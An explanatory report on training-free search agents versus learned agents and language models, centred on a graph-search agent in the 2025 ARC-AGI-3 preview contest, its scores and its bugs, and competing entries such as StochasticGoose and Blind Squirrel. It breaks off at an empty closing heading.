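# Training-free search baselines against learned agents in AI evaluation

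## What a training-free search agent is and what it is compared with

A training-free search agent is a program that works through a game or another interactive task by trying actions, recording where each one leads, and going back to try those it has not tried yet. Its behaviour comes from rules that a person wrote and from the record it builds, and nobody fits it to data before or during the test. Most agents in current AI research are learned agents, whose behaviour depends on parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that a training process has fitted to data. Researchers often run something simple on the same test as a baseline for the learned agent's score, and they expect it to score lower. On several benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, a search agent has instead beaten trained neural networks and large language models, but what to conclude from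 that is less obvious than it looks.

### A game with nine states

In a simple example game, a piece starts on square 3 of a row of five squares. The player has two actions, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the piece where it was. Square 1 holds a switch that turns on when the piece lands there and then stays on. Square 5 is an exit that works only once the switch is on.

The squares, the switch and the exit make up the environment, and the program that chooses the moves is the agent. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from trial and reward), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even if the agent knows exactly how it works.

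A state is a description of the situation that includes everything about the past that matters for the future. In this game, a state is the piece's position plus the switch setting, because square 4 with the switch off and square 4 with the switch on have different futures. The game has nine states: squares 2 to 5 with the switch off, and squares 1 to 5 with it on. An observation is what the agent sees of the state, which may not be all of it. A reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, say 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. An episode is one play from start to finish, and a reset puts the environment back at the start. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, a guide to a software library for running such environments, describes two commands for running an episode: one resets the game and returns the first observation, and the other takes an action and returns the next observation,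 the reward, and whether the episode is over.

If we draw every state as a node and every action as an arrow, we get the game's state graph (moves into walls left out):

```
switch off:        2 <-> 3 <-> 4 <-> 5       (start at 3)
                  /
switch on:       1 <-> 2 <-> 3 <-> 4 --> 5   (exit)
```

There is no way back from the lower row to the upper one, short of a reset.

### Random play, breadth-first search and the nearest untried action

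The shortest solution takes six actions, two to the left and four to the right. A random agent, which picks each action uniformly at random from those allowed, needs 34 on average, 14 to reach the switch and 20 more to get from there to the exit. It wastes most of them because it keeps no record of what it has tried and can walk into the same wall repeatedly.

Breadth-first search, the textbook systematic method, examines every state one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on, so the first route it finds to the exit is a shortest one. In the row game it finds the exit after trying at most 16 actions. However, to get from one state to the next, the agent may have to restore a saved copy of the game, or reset and replay its moves. For example, "square 1, switch on" and "square 5, switch off" are both two actions from the start, but an agent that has just examined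 the first cannot walk to the second.

Even where a searcher can walk back to an earlier place, doing so can require a lot of travel. Awerbuch, Betke and colleagues pointed out in their 1995 memo *Piecemeal Graph Exploration by a Mobile Robot* that breadth-first search is efficient only for a searcher that can "teleport" between places. Their example is a robot that starts in the middle of a long line. If it visits places strictly in order of distance from its starting point, it shuttles back and forth between the two ends of the explored stretch, and its total travel grows with the square of the line's length.

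An agent that has to walk from state to state does better with a greedier rule. If its current state has an untried action, the agent takes it; otherwise, it follows known transitions to the nearest state that has one. The visited states with untried actions are called the search frontier (unrelated to "frontier models", the most capable AI models of the day). In *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), Koenig and Simmons described this rule, "go to the closest state with an unexplored action", as the behaviour that reinforcement learning researchers were already trying to approximate.

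In one run of that rule in the row game, the piece goes right to 4, right to 5, and right again into the wall. Everything to the right has now proved a dead end, so the piece goes left through 4, 3 and 2 to the switch, then right four times to the exit, for a total of eleven actions. If the agent chooses at random among equally near untried actions, it needs 15.4 actions on average and at most 24. The random agent has no upper limit on the number of actions it may take.

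The gap between 15 and 34 is small, but it widens quickly as the row gets longer. In a row of 50 squares, the trip from the switch to the exit alone takes the random agent 2,450 actions on average. The searching agent needs at most 146 actions.

The greedy rule is good but not optimal. *Graph Learning with a Nearest Neighbor Approach* (Koenig and Smirnov, 1996) proved that, on maps where every step can be reversed, the rule's worst-case travel is at most about the total length of all the connections times the logarithm of the number of places. Koenig's *Exploring Unknown Environments with Real-Time Search or Reinforcement Learning* later showed that a similar rule, which always goes to the nearest unvisited state, performs worse in the worst case than depth-first search, which follows one path to its end and then backs up.

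One-way moves can add far more steps. Koenig and Simmons constructed a game with *n* states in which a wrong action can send the agent back to any earlier state. They showed that every method that starts without knowing what the actions do can need (*n*³ − *n*)/6 steps, or 165 for ten states. Better bookkeeping cannot beat this bound, but having some idea in advance of which action to try first would help.

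### Training-free is not knowledge-free

The designer usually supplies such ideas. If the row game's screen had a countdown timer and the agent compared whole screens, every screen would look new and the agent could not tell when it had returned to an earlier position. A designer who tells the program to ignore the timer is giving it knowledge of the game. The ARC-AGI-3 agent in Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, masks status bars in this way and ranks the things it could click on by how much they look like buttons.

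The term "training-free" also needs care because the agent does acquire information. Koenig and Simmons even speak of it "learning a map". But the map only records what happened, so it does not help in a state the agent has never visited, whereas fitted parameters produce some response, good or bad, to situations that never came up in training.

### Four kinds of opponent

A network trained on the task has played many episodes before the test starts, and training has adjusted its parameters to increase reward. During the test, it mostly reacts to the current state. It may have made far more moves in training than the search agent will ever make, and the test score does not reflect that earlier play.

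Other networks keep learning during the test, using the test as their data. The best-known results of this kind come from static puzzles, in which the solver takes no actions. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, its report on a benchmark of small games without instructions, reports that brute-force program search won the 2020 contest on its original puzzle set with about 20%. In 2024, test-time training, which adjusts a network on the puzzle it is trying to solve, reached 53.5% on that set's private test. Learning can therefore beat search if the test provides something to learn from, but a game that gives no feedback until a level is complete provides very little.

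A language model has learned from text and other data, usually none of it about the game being played, and it needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and passes on its actions. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) lists planning, lasting memory and tools among the usual additions. The harness can matter more than the model. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the ARC Prize Foundation found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with one that outside researchers had built. In another game, the same model scored 0.0% both ways. The Foundation attributes this contrast to human knowledge of particular games entering through the harness, which seems right. A language model's loss can therefore reflect its harness rather than the model itself.

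The last comparison is with a hand-written expert program, which is also training-free but encodes a strategy for only one game. Any advantage it has over a general search agent comes from its author's understanding of that game. In the row game, for example, the strategy "go left until the switch is on, then go right" solves the puzzle in the minimum six actions but is useless in other games.

### What search needs from the environment

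Search works best when the same action in the same state always has the same result, because the agent then needs only one trial to learn where that action leads. If one move in ten goes the wrong way, the agent has to estimate the probability of each result, which takes many trials.

Hidden information causes a similar failure. Suppose the row game's screen does not show the switch, and the agent has already explored the right-hand side and found an exit that doesn't work. It then turns on the switch, which makes the exit work, but its map shows no untried actions, so it stops searching. Rudakov and colleagues say their method would fail with random outcomes or a partly hidden state.

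Then there is the question of what the agent may do with the game itself. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, distinguish three arrangements:

- With online access, the agent can only act or start over.
- With local access, it can also return directly to any state it has already seen.
- With random access, it can ask what any action would do in any state, visited or not.

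Simulator access, the permission to copy, save or restore the environment's state, gives an agent at least the second of these. It is very valuable, including to learned agents. When Yin and colleagues let networks jump back during training to states they were unsure about, many of them easily solved Deep Sea, an exploration test on which they had earned nothing with online access. A fairly simple network also passed the human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard Atari game. Yin and colleagues removed simulator access before the final test, but they note that tree-search methods usually keep it while being scored.

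The remaining condition is whether the agent knows the rules. An agent that knows the row game's rules can find the six-move solution on its internal map before moving the piece, while one that doesn't has to use real moves to learn them. This matters a lot when the score counts moves. In ARC-AGI-3, for instance, only an input that affects the game counts as an action, and internal reasoning does not. Knowing the rules turns a problem of exploration into one of computation, which computers are good at, but the problem can still be hard. Sutton and Barto give the example of Rubik's cube, which a person can understand completely and still be unable to solve.

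### When search wins, what has lost?

If a search agent outscores a learned one, the benchmark may be weak because it rewards persistence where its makers meant to reward understanding. The learned agent may also be weak at something it should be able to do, or the comparison may be unfair because the two agents ran under different conditions. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same result, and each requires different evidence.

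A state graph can show that a benchmark is weak. If a level has few states, or random play often wins it, an agent can score high without understanding anything. A benchmark's makers can check for this before publishing. The ARC Prize Foundation used software to build state graphs of its own levels, similar to the one above but far larger, and calculated how often a random agent would win. Its limit was one win in 10,000 tries. Opening levels are deliberately easy, and on the first level of the game ls20 the chance is exactly 1 in 355, so a program that can play all day can easily win by chance, though a person pressing buttons probably wouldn't.

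A comparison can show that the learned agent is weak only if both sides have the same information and the same number of tries. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sets up three such tasks. In the first, the player looks for the highest point of a hidden curve; in the second, for the best node in a tree that has tempting dead-end branches; and in the third, for the true-or-false settings that satisfy the most hidden conditions. The paper compares the learned agent with heuristics a few lines long. For the hidden curve, the heuristic spreads 80% of its tries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found so far.

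With 36 tries, OpenAI's GPT-5 (not in reasoning mode) reached 0.85 of the maximum on the curve, 0.58 on the tree and 0.68 on the conditions, while the heuristics reached 0.94, 0.94 and 0.77. The models settled too early on decent solutions. Splitting the same number of tries among several independent runs improved their results, which is hard to explain unless they had settled too early, since splitting provably cannot help a player who already searches optimally on these tasks.

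These models date from 2025, and the weakness seems to come more from their training than from a fixed limit. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that, in three interactive environments, language-model agents trained only to complete tasks mostly gained little or nothing from a separate exploration stage, and sometimes did worse with it. Agents whose training alternated between completing tasks and exploring made use of that stage.

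Listing results obtained under different conditions in one table can easily create an unfair comparison by accident. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) therefore lists ARC-AGI-3 systems in two groups. One group ran offline on a single GPU with a nine-hour limit, on games nobody outside had seen. The other consists of frontier models that companies serve over the internet, which played the public games with no such limit. The two groups' scores also use different formulas, so a merged ranking would mix differences between agents with differences in hardware, time, games and scoring.

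## How the graph-search agent for ARC-AGI-3 works

On July 17, 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation released three small video games as a preview of ARC-AGI-3 and invited developers to write agents that could play them. Evgenii Rudakov entered a graph-search agent, which Rudakov and colleagues described in a paper that December. Like the searcher in the row game, the agent follows the basic rule of going to the nearest untried action. It needs extra components because it receives only an image of the game and may have thousands of places to click.

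### The preview games

The preview had six games, each named with a four-character code. Developers could practise on ls20, ft09 and vc33. The other three, sp80, lp85 and as66, stayed private during the contest. Performance on these private games determined the final ranking, under the rules of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025). Each game has between eight and ten levels, for a total of 52.

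The player gets no instructions. After each action the game returns a frame, or several in a row if something is moving across the screen. A frame is a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The only sign of progress is that a new level begins when the player completes the current one. Each frame has a status bar with a step counter, and the level restarts when the counter runs out.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes the three public games. In ls20, the player moves around a map, transforming a symbol and bringing it to a matching object. In ft09, the player makes a set of cells match a pattern on the screen. In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until they reach the right heights. An agent has to work out all of this for itself or finish the levels without understanding it.

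The controls differ between games. ls20 has four arrow keys. In ft09, vc33 and lp85, the player can click any cell of the frame, which makes 4,096 possible actions per turn. sp80 and as66 combine arrows and clicks, for 4,100. An agent that tried every cell in every state of a click game would use up its time on the first few states.

In other respects, the games suit a search agent well. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and nothing moves until the player acts. But the preview had no undo button, so an agent could return to an earlier state only by playing its way there or restarting the level.

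### From a picture to a state

The agent first divides the frame into connected patches of a single colour. It then treats each patch as one click target, so a frame with 30 patches has 30 possible clicks instead of 4,096. This assumes that the click's position within a patch doesn't matter.

Next, it looks for patches that probably belong to a status bar and masks them, which means it ignores them when comparing frames. In games with clicks, it also sorts the patches into five priority tiers by how likely each one is to be a button or another object that responds, judging by size, shape and how much the colour stands out. Probable status bars go into the lowest tier, so the agent clicks them only when it has no higher-tier patches left to try.

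Finally, the agent identifies the state by hashing the masked frame into a short code, which is always the same for identical masked frames. If the code is already in the graph, the agent has been in this state before; otherwise, it adds a new node. For each node, the graph stores the possible actions and their tiers, which actions the agent has tried, where they led, and how far away the nearest untried action is in each direction.

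### Choosing the next action

The agent keeps a priority threshold, which at first admits only the top tier. At each turn it does the following:

1. If the current state has untried actions within the threshold, it picks one of them at random and records the result.
2. Otherwise, it takes a step along the shortest known path to a state that has such an action.
3. If it can reach no such state, it lowers the threshold by one tier and goes back to step 1.

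The threshold is the main difference from the plain nearest-untried-action rule. Because of it, the agent will cross the whole graph to click a promising patch before it clicks a less promising one in its current state. In a game like ls20, which has no clicks to rank, the two rules are essentially the same.

Here is a made-up level, much smaller than a real one, with a frame of 16 × 6 cells:

```
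PPPPPPPPPPPPPPPP    step counter
................
..RRR......BBB..
..RRR......BBB..
................
.......G........
```

Clicking the left square switches it between red and yellow, and clicking the right square switches it between blue and white. Clicking the green cell completes the level only if the squares are yellow and white. Every click removes one cell of the purple counter, and the sixteenth click restarts the level. The shortest solution takes three clicks, on the left square, the right square and then the green cell.

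The frame has 96 cells but only five patches: the counter, the background, the two squares and the green cell. Suppose the agent puts the squares in the top tier, the green cell in the second, the background in the third and the counter in the fifth. With the counter masked, the level has four states, one for each combination of colours.

In one possible run, the agent clicks left, left, right, left, right, right, left, right. By then it has tried both squares in all four states and is back at red and blue. It has no untried actions left in the top tier, so it lowers the threshold and clicks the green cell, which does nothing. It clicks left to reach yellow and blue and tries the green cell again, but nothing happens. Then it clicks right to reach yellow and white, and clicking the green cell there completes the level on the thirteenth click.

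The agent had already reached yellow and white after its fourth click and was one click from the end, but the threshold kept it from clicking the green cell. The tiers save a lot of time when they rank the important cells highly, but slow the search when they rank those cells too low.

If the agent fails to mask the counter, it can mistake a position it has already seen for a new one. Clicking left twice brings back the red and blue squares, but the counter is now two cells shorter, so the hash is different and the agent adds a new node with nothing tried in it. Clicks on the two squares alone now lead to 31 different frames instead of four, with 62 top-tier actions to try instead of eight. The agent also has to restart the level to return to a frame with a longer counter. It needs at least four full attempts, or 64 clicks, before it tries the green cell. In a real game, with a longer counter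 and more patches, it might never try that cell.

Other displays can have the same effect. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's own graph of the first level of ls20 has three repeating states because the player gets three lives.

Masking too much also causes errors, because the agent then treats different situations as the same one and marks untried actions as tried. It can be hard to tell a display from part of the game in a still picture. In the opening frame of a later game, m0r0, the perception software in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* finds two identical blue squares and reports that they might be a count of lives, items or tiles.

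### What each component adds

Rudakov and colleagues started with a random agent and added components one at a time to see which ones mattered. They stopped every run at 4,000 actions per game, about as many as the best language-model entry had managed in the competition, and took the median of five runs.

The random agent finished three public levels and six private ones. Clicking patches instead of single cells helped a lot on the public games, where the agent finished five levels of vc33 and two of ft09. It helped a little on the private games, where the agent now finished a level of lp85. The next version also preferred actions it had not tried in its current state, but it could not yet use the graph to travel to other states. This change did not help, and the result on as66 fell slightly, to four levels. The full agent finished 19 levels, seven of them on as66.

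The 4,000-action test therefore shows no gain from the graph on ft09 and vc33, where random clicking on patches finished as many levels as the full agent did. The clearest gain from the graph is on as66. Preferring untried actions achieved little without the graph, probably because an agent that has tried everything in its current state still needs a way to reach the next useful state.

None of these versions isolates the effect of the status-bar mask or the five tiers. The toy level suggests that the mask is essential in any game with a visible counter, but the experiments do not measure how many more levels the agent solves with it.

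### The eight-hour runs

The competition allowed eight hours and ten actions per second, shared among the three private games, or at most 96,000 actions per game. Rudakov and colleagues ran the agent for the full time themselves and report that it solved medians of 16 private and 14 public levels, or 30 of the 52. The total is probably 29, because their level-by-level results show at most 13 public levels solved. No run got beyond level 3 of ft09, level 2 of ls20 or level 8 of vc33.

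| Game | Controls | Levels in game | Finished within 4,000 actions | Finished in the long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ft09 | clicks | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| ls20 | arrows | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| vc33 | clicks | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| sp80 | arrows and clicks | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| lp85 | clicks | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| as66 | arrows and clicks | 9 | 7 | 9 |

The last column gives the median run for each game, calculated from the share of runs that finished each level. The agent completed all of as66 in every run, and the medians for each level add up to only about 9,000 actions. Its worst game was ls20, where it completed no additional levels with 24 times the budget.

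The number of actions the agent needs can change sharply from one level to the next. In vc33, it took about 660 actions to finish the first five levels combined, then about 69,000 for the sixth, 4,700 for the seventh and 900 for the eighth. The number also varies widely between runs, because the agent chooses at random among untried actions in the same state. On the third level of lp85, the fastest of the five runs needed about 10,000 actions and the slowest about 82,000.

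The agent needed about 3,200 actions for the second level of ls20 alone. By comparison, ARC Prize's charts of human play stop at 600 actions for an entire game, although some players needed more.

### Why it gets stuck on ft09 and ls20

Rudakov and colleagues attribute the failures to state spaces too large to search, citing ft09 from level 6 and ls20 from level 3. However, none of their runs finished level 4 of ft09, so the failures on that game begin before level 6.

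The game ft09 shows the reason most clearly. *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes a later ARC-AGI-3 agent, defines the game formally. A state is the colour of every answer cell, and a click changes a cell to the next colour in a fixed order. In later levels, a click may also change neighbouring cells. The goal squares show which colour each answer cell should have.

A level with 16 answer cells and two colours has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible states, which is close to the whole action budget. With three colours, it has 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. But a player who understands the goal squares needs at most two clicks per cell, or 32 in all, as long as each click changes only one cell. The graph can't help the agent here because it doesn't mark a board with 15 of the 16 cells correct as more promising than any other.

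In ls20, each level adds something new to keep track of. The first level has a key whose shape the player must change to open the exit. The second adds pallets that refill the step counter, and the third adds the key's colour. Suppose a map has 100 places to stand and three refills, and the key has four shapes and four colours. That makes 100 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 12,800 states, where the 8 comes from each refill being either used or unused. With four arrow keys to try in each state, the agent has 51,200 actions to test, not counting the moves needed to travel between states. If the key can also rotate into four positions, both totals quadruple.

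The step counter probably makes things worse, because when it runs out, the piece returns to the start with the original key, and the agent has to repeat all its earlier changes to the key before it can continue from where it stopped.

### The reset bug

In the official evaluation, the agent completed 12 private levels, placing third by that measure. Rudakov and colleagues later got a median of 16 and traced the difference to a bug that kept the program from marking an action as tried if it caused a reset.

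When a move loses the game, ARC Prize's interface accepts only a reset command, so the agent goes back to the start. The nearest untried action in its graph is still the losing move, so the agent returns to it and makes it again. Because the graph never changes, the agent can repeat this until its time runs out. ARC Prize counted 278,158 actions for this entry, close to the maximum of 288,000 for the three games together, but it's unclear how many of them were part of such loops.

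A level also restarts when the step counter runs out, and the last action may have been harmless, so the obvious repair of recording the reset as that action's result can be misleading. Because the agent masks the counter, it can't tell a state with 50 steps left from the same state with one step left, even though the same action leads somewhere new with 50 steps left and back to the start with one. The mask keeps the graph small but makes a deterministic game look slightly random to the agent.

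### What the designers put in by hand

The agent has several fixed, built-in assumptions about what games look like: a patch of one colour is a single object, status displays are not part of the game state, and buttons tend to have certain sizes, shapes and colours. Even if clicking a certain kind of patch does nothing throughout level 1, the agent gives that kind of patch the same priority in level 8.

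Such knowledge comes so naturally to people that they easily overlook it. In *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) tried to write programs by hand for two of the public games and found that about 80% of the code dealt with vision. One small function counted the remaining steps by looking for single purple pixels near the top of the frame. He realised that he had built a lot of knowledge into it: that these pixels stand for steps, stay in the same place, and disappear over time.

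The graph-search agent can ignore counters without interpreting them. Unlike a hand-written solver for ls20, it has no built-in rules about keys, exits or matching colours. Its best result came on as66, a private game, even though the designers had the three public games to look at when they chose its rules and could have made them too specific. Rudakov and colleagues say it did best on vc33 and as66 because the objects that stand out in those games are also the ones that respond, as the designers had guessed buttons would.

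### Stated limits

The first limitation Rudakov and colleagues give is that computation grows in proportion to the number of states. This is a problem in games like ft09, where each additional cell multiplies the number of states. A faster computer would not help much, because the competition also limited actions per second.

Their second limit is that the agent needs a game with nothing random or hidden. ARC-AGI-3 games come close to meeting this condition. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes them as deterministic programs with a hidden state that changes only when the player acts, and calls them "nearly fully observable" because the frame shows the whole board. But Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) argue in *Tycho* that a useful model of a deterministic game with hidden state has to retain hidden facts from earlier play as well as explain the visible frame.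 The graph-search agent can't store such facts, because it uses the same node for any two situations with the same masked frame.

The last level of ls20 breaks the condition. *Memento 3* (2026) describes a fog there that covers everything outside the player's immediate surroundings, so the same view could belong to different situations. The agent's runs on ls20 did not test this weakness because they all ended on level 3, five levels before the fog.

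## Did search beat the language models? The 2025 preview results re-examined

The graph-search agent finished 12 levels in the preview contest's official evaluation, and the best language-model entries finished five. Rudakov and colleagues concluded that their method substantially outperforms agents built on frontier models. However, ARC Prize also gave each entry a percentage score that depends on how many actions it needed for each level, and the graph-search agent scored lower than all three language-model entries.

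### The contest table

ARC Prize received 12 submissions, ran eight of them on the three private games, and listed seven in its recap. The private games have 25 levels in total. The graph agent entered under the name Explore It Till You Solve It.

| Entry | Type | Score | Levels finished | Games completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Smart random (neural network) | 12.58% | 18 | 2 | 255,964 |
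| Blind Squirrel | Smart random (rules) | 6.71% | 13 | 1 | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Smart random (frame graph) | 3.64% | 12 | 0 | 278,158 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Smart random (rules) | 2.24% | 11 | 1 | 39,881 |
| Fluxonian | Language model writing code | 8.04% | 5 | 0 | 11,890 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model that watches video | 4.37% | 5 | 0 | 7,226 |
| Tomas Engine | Language model (crashed often) | 3.70% | 1 | 0 | 79 |

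"Smart random" is ARC Prize's label for agents that choose partly at random but have some way of favouring promising actions.

The graph agent ranks third by levels completed but sixth by percentage score, ahead of only GuidedRandomAgent. The rules ARC Prize published in July ranked agents by levels completed and used action counts only to break ties. Blind Squirrel therefore won second prize with 13 levels, although Fluxonian ranked above it, in second place, by percentage score.

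The graph agent seems to have missed at least one level of as66 because of the reset bug. It completed that level in every later run but not in the official one. Its median of 16 levels in the later runs would have put it second.

### Twelve levels and a lower score

To calculate the percentage, ARC Prize compares the number of actions a human needed for a level with the number the agent used. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a human earns 50% for the level, and a level it doesn't finish earns nothing. ARC Prize averages the levels to get a score for each game, then averages the games. (The later RHAE score also squares the ratio.)

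Suppose a game has eight levels and a person needs 20 actions for each. One agent finishes two levels in 40 actions each, so it earns 50% on both and 12.5% for the game. Another agent finishes all eight levels but takes 2,000 actions on each, so it earns 1% per level and 1% for the game. The second agent finishes four times as many levels but gets less than a tenth of the first agent's score.

Tomas Engine, the entry with the fewest actions, provides a check on this arithmetic. It finished one level and scored 3.70%. The game as66 has nine levels, so finishing one as efficiently as a human is worth a ninth of that game and a twenty-seventh of the total, or 3.70%. In the other two games, which have eight levels each, a level is worth up to 4.17%.

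On this scale, Fluxonian's 8.04% equals full credit on about two levels, earned across five. The graph agent's 3.64% equals slightly less than full credit on one level, earned across twelve. So Fluxonian was much more efficient on the levels it finished. Even if the graph agent had earned all its credit on its five best levels, it would have averaged about 20% on them, compared with about 40% for Fluxonian.

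The action totals also support this. The graph agent used 278,158 actions, or about 23,000 per finished level, while Fluxonian used 11,890, or about 2,400 per finished level. But these totals are only a rough guide, because they include actions on levels the agent never finished, which don't affect the percentage. For example, GuidedRandomAgent used a seventh as many actions as the graph agent and finished only one level fewer, but still scored lower.

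Each ranking has a weakness as a measure of ability. Counting levels gives a fast program credit for trying thousands of useless actions. The percentage puts Tomas Engine, which finished one level, ahead of an agent that finished twelve, but by only 0.06 points, and ARC Prize calculated the scores from preliminary human results. The percentage also judges entrants by how few actions they used, which the rules had said would matter only in a tie, so an agent with eight hours to finish as many levels as possible had no reason to save actions.

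### GPT-4.1 as the frontier model

Rudakov and colleagues chose Fluxonian as their language-model comparison. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to read the frames and write Python code to play the game. It was a sensible choice among the contest entries because no other language-model entry beat it on either measure, but it poorly represented frontier models in general.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, the same week as o3. Unlike GPT-4.1, o3 works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This difference probably matters a lot here, since in *ARC-AGI-3* the ARC Prize Foundation says this kind of reasoning, starting with o1 and o3, first enabled language models to adapt to puzzles unlike those in their training data.

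OpenAI also had a newer system for acting on a computer, ChatGPT agent, which is not among the seven entries in the table. The Decoder reported at the preview's launch that Zhiqing Sun, an OpenAI researcher, had written on X that the agent could already solve the first game. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the contest as a survey of what language models could do that summer.

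Speed was another handicap. Fluxonian had to wait for a call to the model before every move, so it made only about 4,000 moves per game, while the contest's limits allowed up to 96,000. If it ran for the full eight hours, it took about 2.4 seconds per move. The rules also required entries that used a commercial model to cost less than $1,000 to reproduce.

Abhiraj built Play Zero Agent, the other language-model entry with five levels, in two weeks and spent about half of that time on a single game, according to his write-up, *ARC AGI 3 Preview Competition*. The program recorded some random play as video and had a model propose ten hypotheses about the game. It then picked a goal, chose moves towards it, and compared the last two frames to check whether it had reached the goal. Most steps used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, although the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did better.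 Google's rate limits caused errors, and when a step failed, the program made a random move.

Some of Abhiraj's problems seem to come from the models themselves. Most of the models were bad at spotting the difference between two frames, which an agent has to do to learn what its last action did. A graph-search program makes that comparison perfectly, with very little computation.

### The same number of actions for everyone

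Rudakov and colleagues stopped some runs at 4,000 actions per game, which allows a fairer comparison. In those runs, the random agent finished six levels of the private games, Fluxonian finished five, and the full graph agent finished ten.

They concluded that the language model did worse than random play, but a difference of one level is too little evidence for that. The random agent's six levels is the median of five runs, while Fluxonian's five comes from its one official run, which Rudakov and colleagues did not repeat because of the cost.

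The graph agent's results show how much luck can matter. If we add up its slowest times for each level of as66, it gets through five levels in 4,000 actions, while with its fastest times it finishes all nine. A run is unlikely to be the slowest or the fastest on every level, but a one-level difference between two agents could easily disappear or reverse in another run.

The gap between ten levels and five is harder to explain by luck. Even at its slowest times, the graph agent would have finished five levels of as66 and one each of sp80 and lp85, seven in total. Fluxonian might have done better in a second run, but it would have needed to finish twice as many levels to match the median.

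The results support a narrower claim than "search outperforms frontier models". With the same number of actions, a graph search finished about twice as many levels as Fluxonian, a program built on GPT-4.1. Seven of the search's ten levels were in one game, as66, and nobody has published how Fluxonian's five were divided among the games. Rudakov and colleagues also give no percentage scores for the 4,000-action runs, so it's unclear which would have scored higher on efficiency.

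### StochasticGoose: learning which actions do something

The contest was not a victory for training-free agents over learned ones either. Both prizewinners fitted neural networks while they played.

Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, a research company in Zurich, built the winner, StochasticGoose, in two weeks. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), an interview with the Tufa Labs team, he explained that ordinary reinforcement learning did not suit the task because the agent is rewarded only for completing a level, which it never plays again. The reward therefore comes too late to help the agent complete that level.

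Smit first tried to reward the agent for curiosity by training a network to predict the next frame and sending the agent wherever the predictions were bad. He couldn't get this working in time, so he settled on a much simpler assumption, that any action that changes the frame is worth trying.

According to Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, the description that accompanies the code, the agent has a small network with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over the image. The network takes in the current frame and estimates, for each of the five keys and for each of the 4,096 cells the agent could click, the probability that the action will change the frame. The agent then does the following:

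1. It picks an action at random, favouring those with high estimates. If the action is a click, it picks the cell in the same way.
2. It compares the frames before and after, and stores the result as "changed" or "unchanged". It stores each combination of frame and action only once, up to 200,000 in all.
3. It trains the network on the stored results to improve its estimates.
4. When it reaches a new level, it throws away both the stored results and what the network has learned, and starts again.

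Suppose the only thing in a frame that responds to clicks is a button of 5 × 5 cells. An agent that clicks cells at random hits it about once in 164 tries. If the network has learned to give each of the button's cells a probability of 0.9 and every other cell 0.01, an agent that picks cells in proportion to these numbers hits the button more than one time in three.

In practice, this kind of learning took a few hundred actions. ARC Prize describes a run on vc33 in which the agent clicked nearly 350 times without any result before it worked out what was clickable and began to use it.

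StochasticGoose learns on each level what responds, whereas the graph agent relies on fixed guesses about buttons. Its network reacts to appearance, so one successful click makes it more likely to choose similar-looking cells. StochasticGoose used about as many actions as the graph agent but finished six more levels, and its percentage score was more than three times as high. Rudakov and colleagues' repaired agent, with a median of 16 levels, would have come closer but still lost.

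StochasticGoose, on the other hand, has no map, so it can't plan a route back to a state with untried actions. The frame can also change without any progress, as it does each time a light is switched on or off. Its network should be much less useful in a game with only arrow keys, where most moves change something, than in a game with thousands of possible clicks.

### Blind Squirrel: learning how far away the goal is

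Will Dick's Blind Squirrel builds a state graph from the frames, as the graph agent does, and it drops actions that change nothing or lead in a loop. But after finishing a level, it also labels what it recorded in that level's graph with distances to the finish, and uses the labels to retrain a small image-recognition network based on ResNet18, a standard design with 18 layers. The network then ranks pairs of states and actions by how promising they look for reaching the next level.

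In the row game from the start of this report, the starting state would get the label 6 because the exit is six actions away. Square 4 with the switch on would get 1. Square 5 with the switch off would get 8, even though the piece is already on the exit, because it has to go to the switch and back. A network trained on such labels could learn that being near the exit is worth little while the switch is off. The plain graph agent never learns this.

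Until it finishes the first level, Blind Squirrel has no distances to learn from and relies on its search. What it learns after that is useful only if the next level resembles the last, and each new level in these games introduces something new. Even so, in the official evaluation it finished one more level than the graph agent, with less than half as many actions. ARC Prize labels it "smart random (rules)", which omits the network.

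### Why the organisers called both winners search

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation describes both prizewinners as "informed search" that covers as many actions as possible "in the hope of encountering a winning combination by chance". In AI textbooks, informed search usually means search guided by an estimate of the distance to the goal. Blind Squirrel fits that definition quite well, but StochasticGoose fits it only loosely because its network estimates whether an action will have any effect, not how far the agent is from the goal.

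The Foundation's point is still fair. Neither agent works out what a game is about and then makes a plan, and their networks only change the order in which they try things. Smit agrees, and told Machine Learning Street Talk that his solution was "basically just to brute force actions" and that he had wanted to see how high he could score in two weeks.

This makes the division between search and learning less useful for interpreting the contest table. The top four entries by levels completed all tried many actions, using little compute for each, whether or not they had a neural network. The next three relied on slow calls to a language model and tried far fewer actions.

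### Weak models or easy games?

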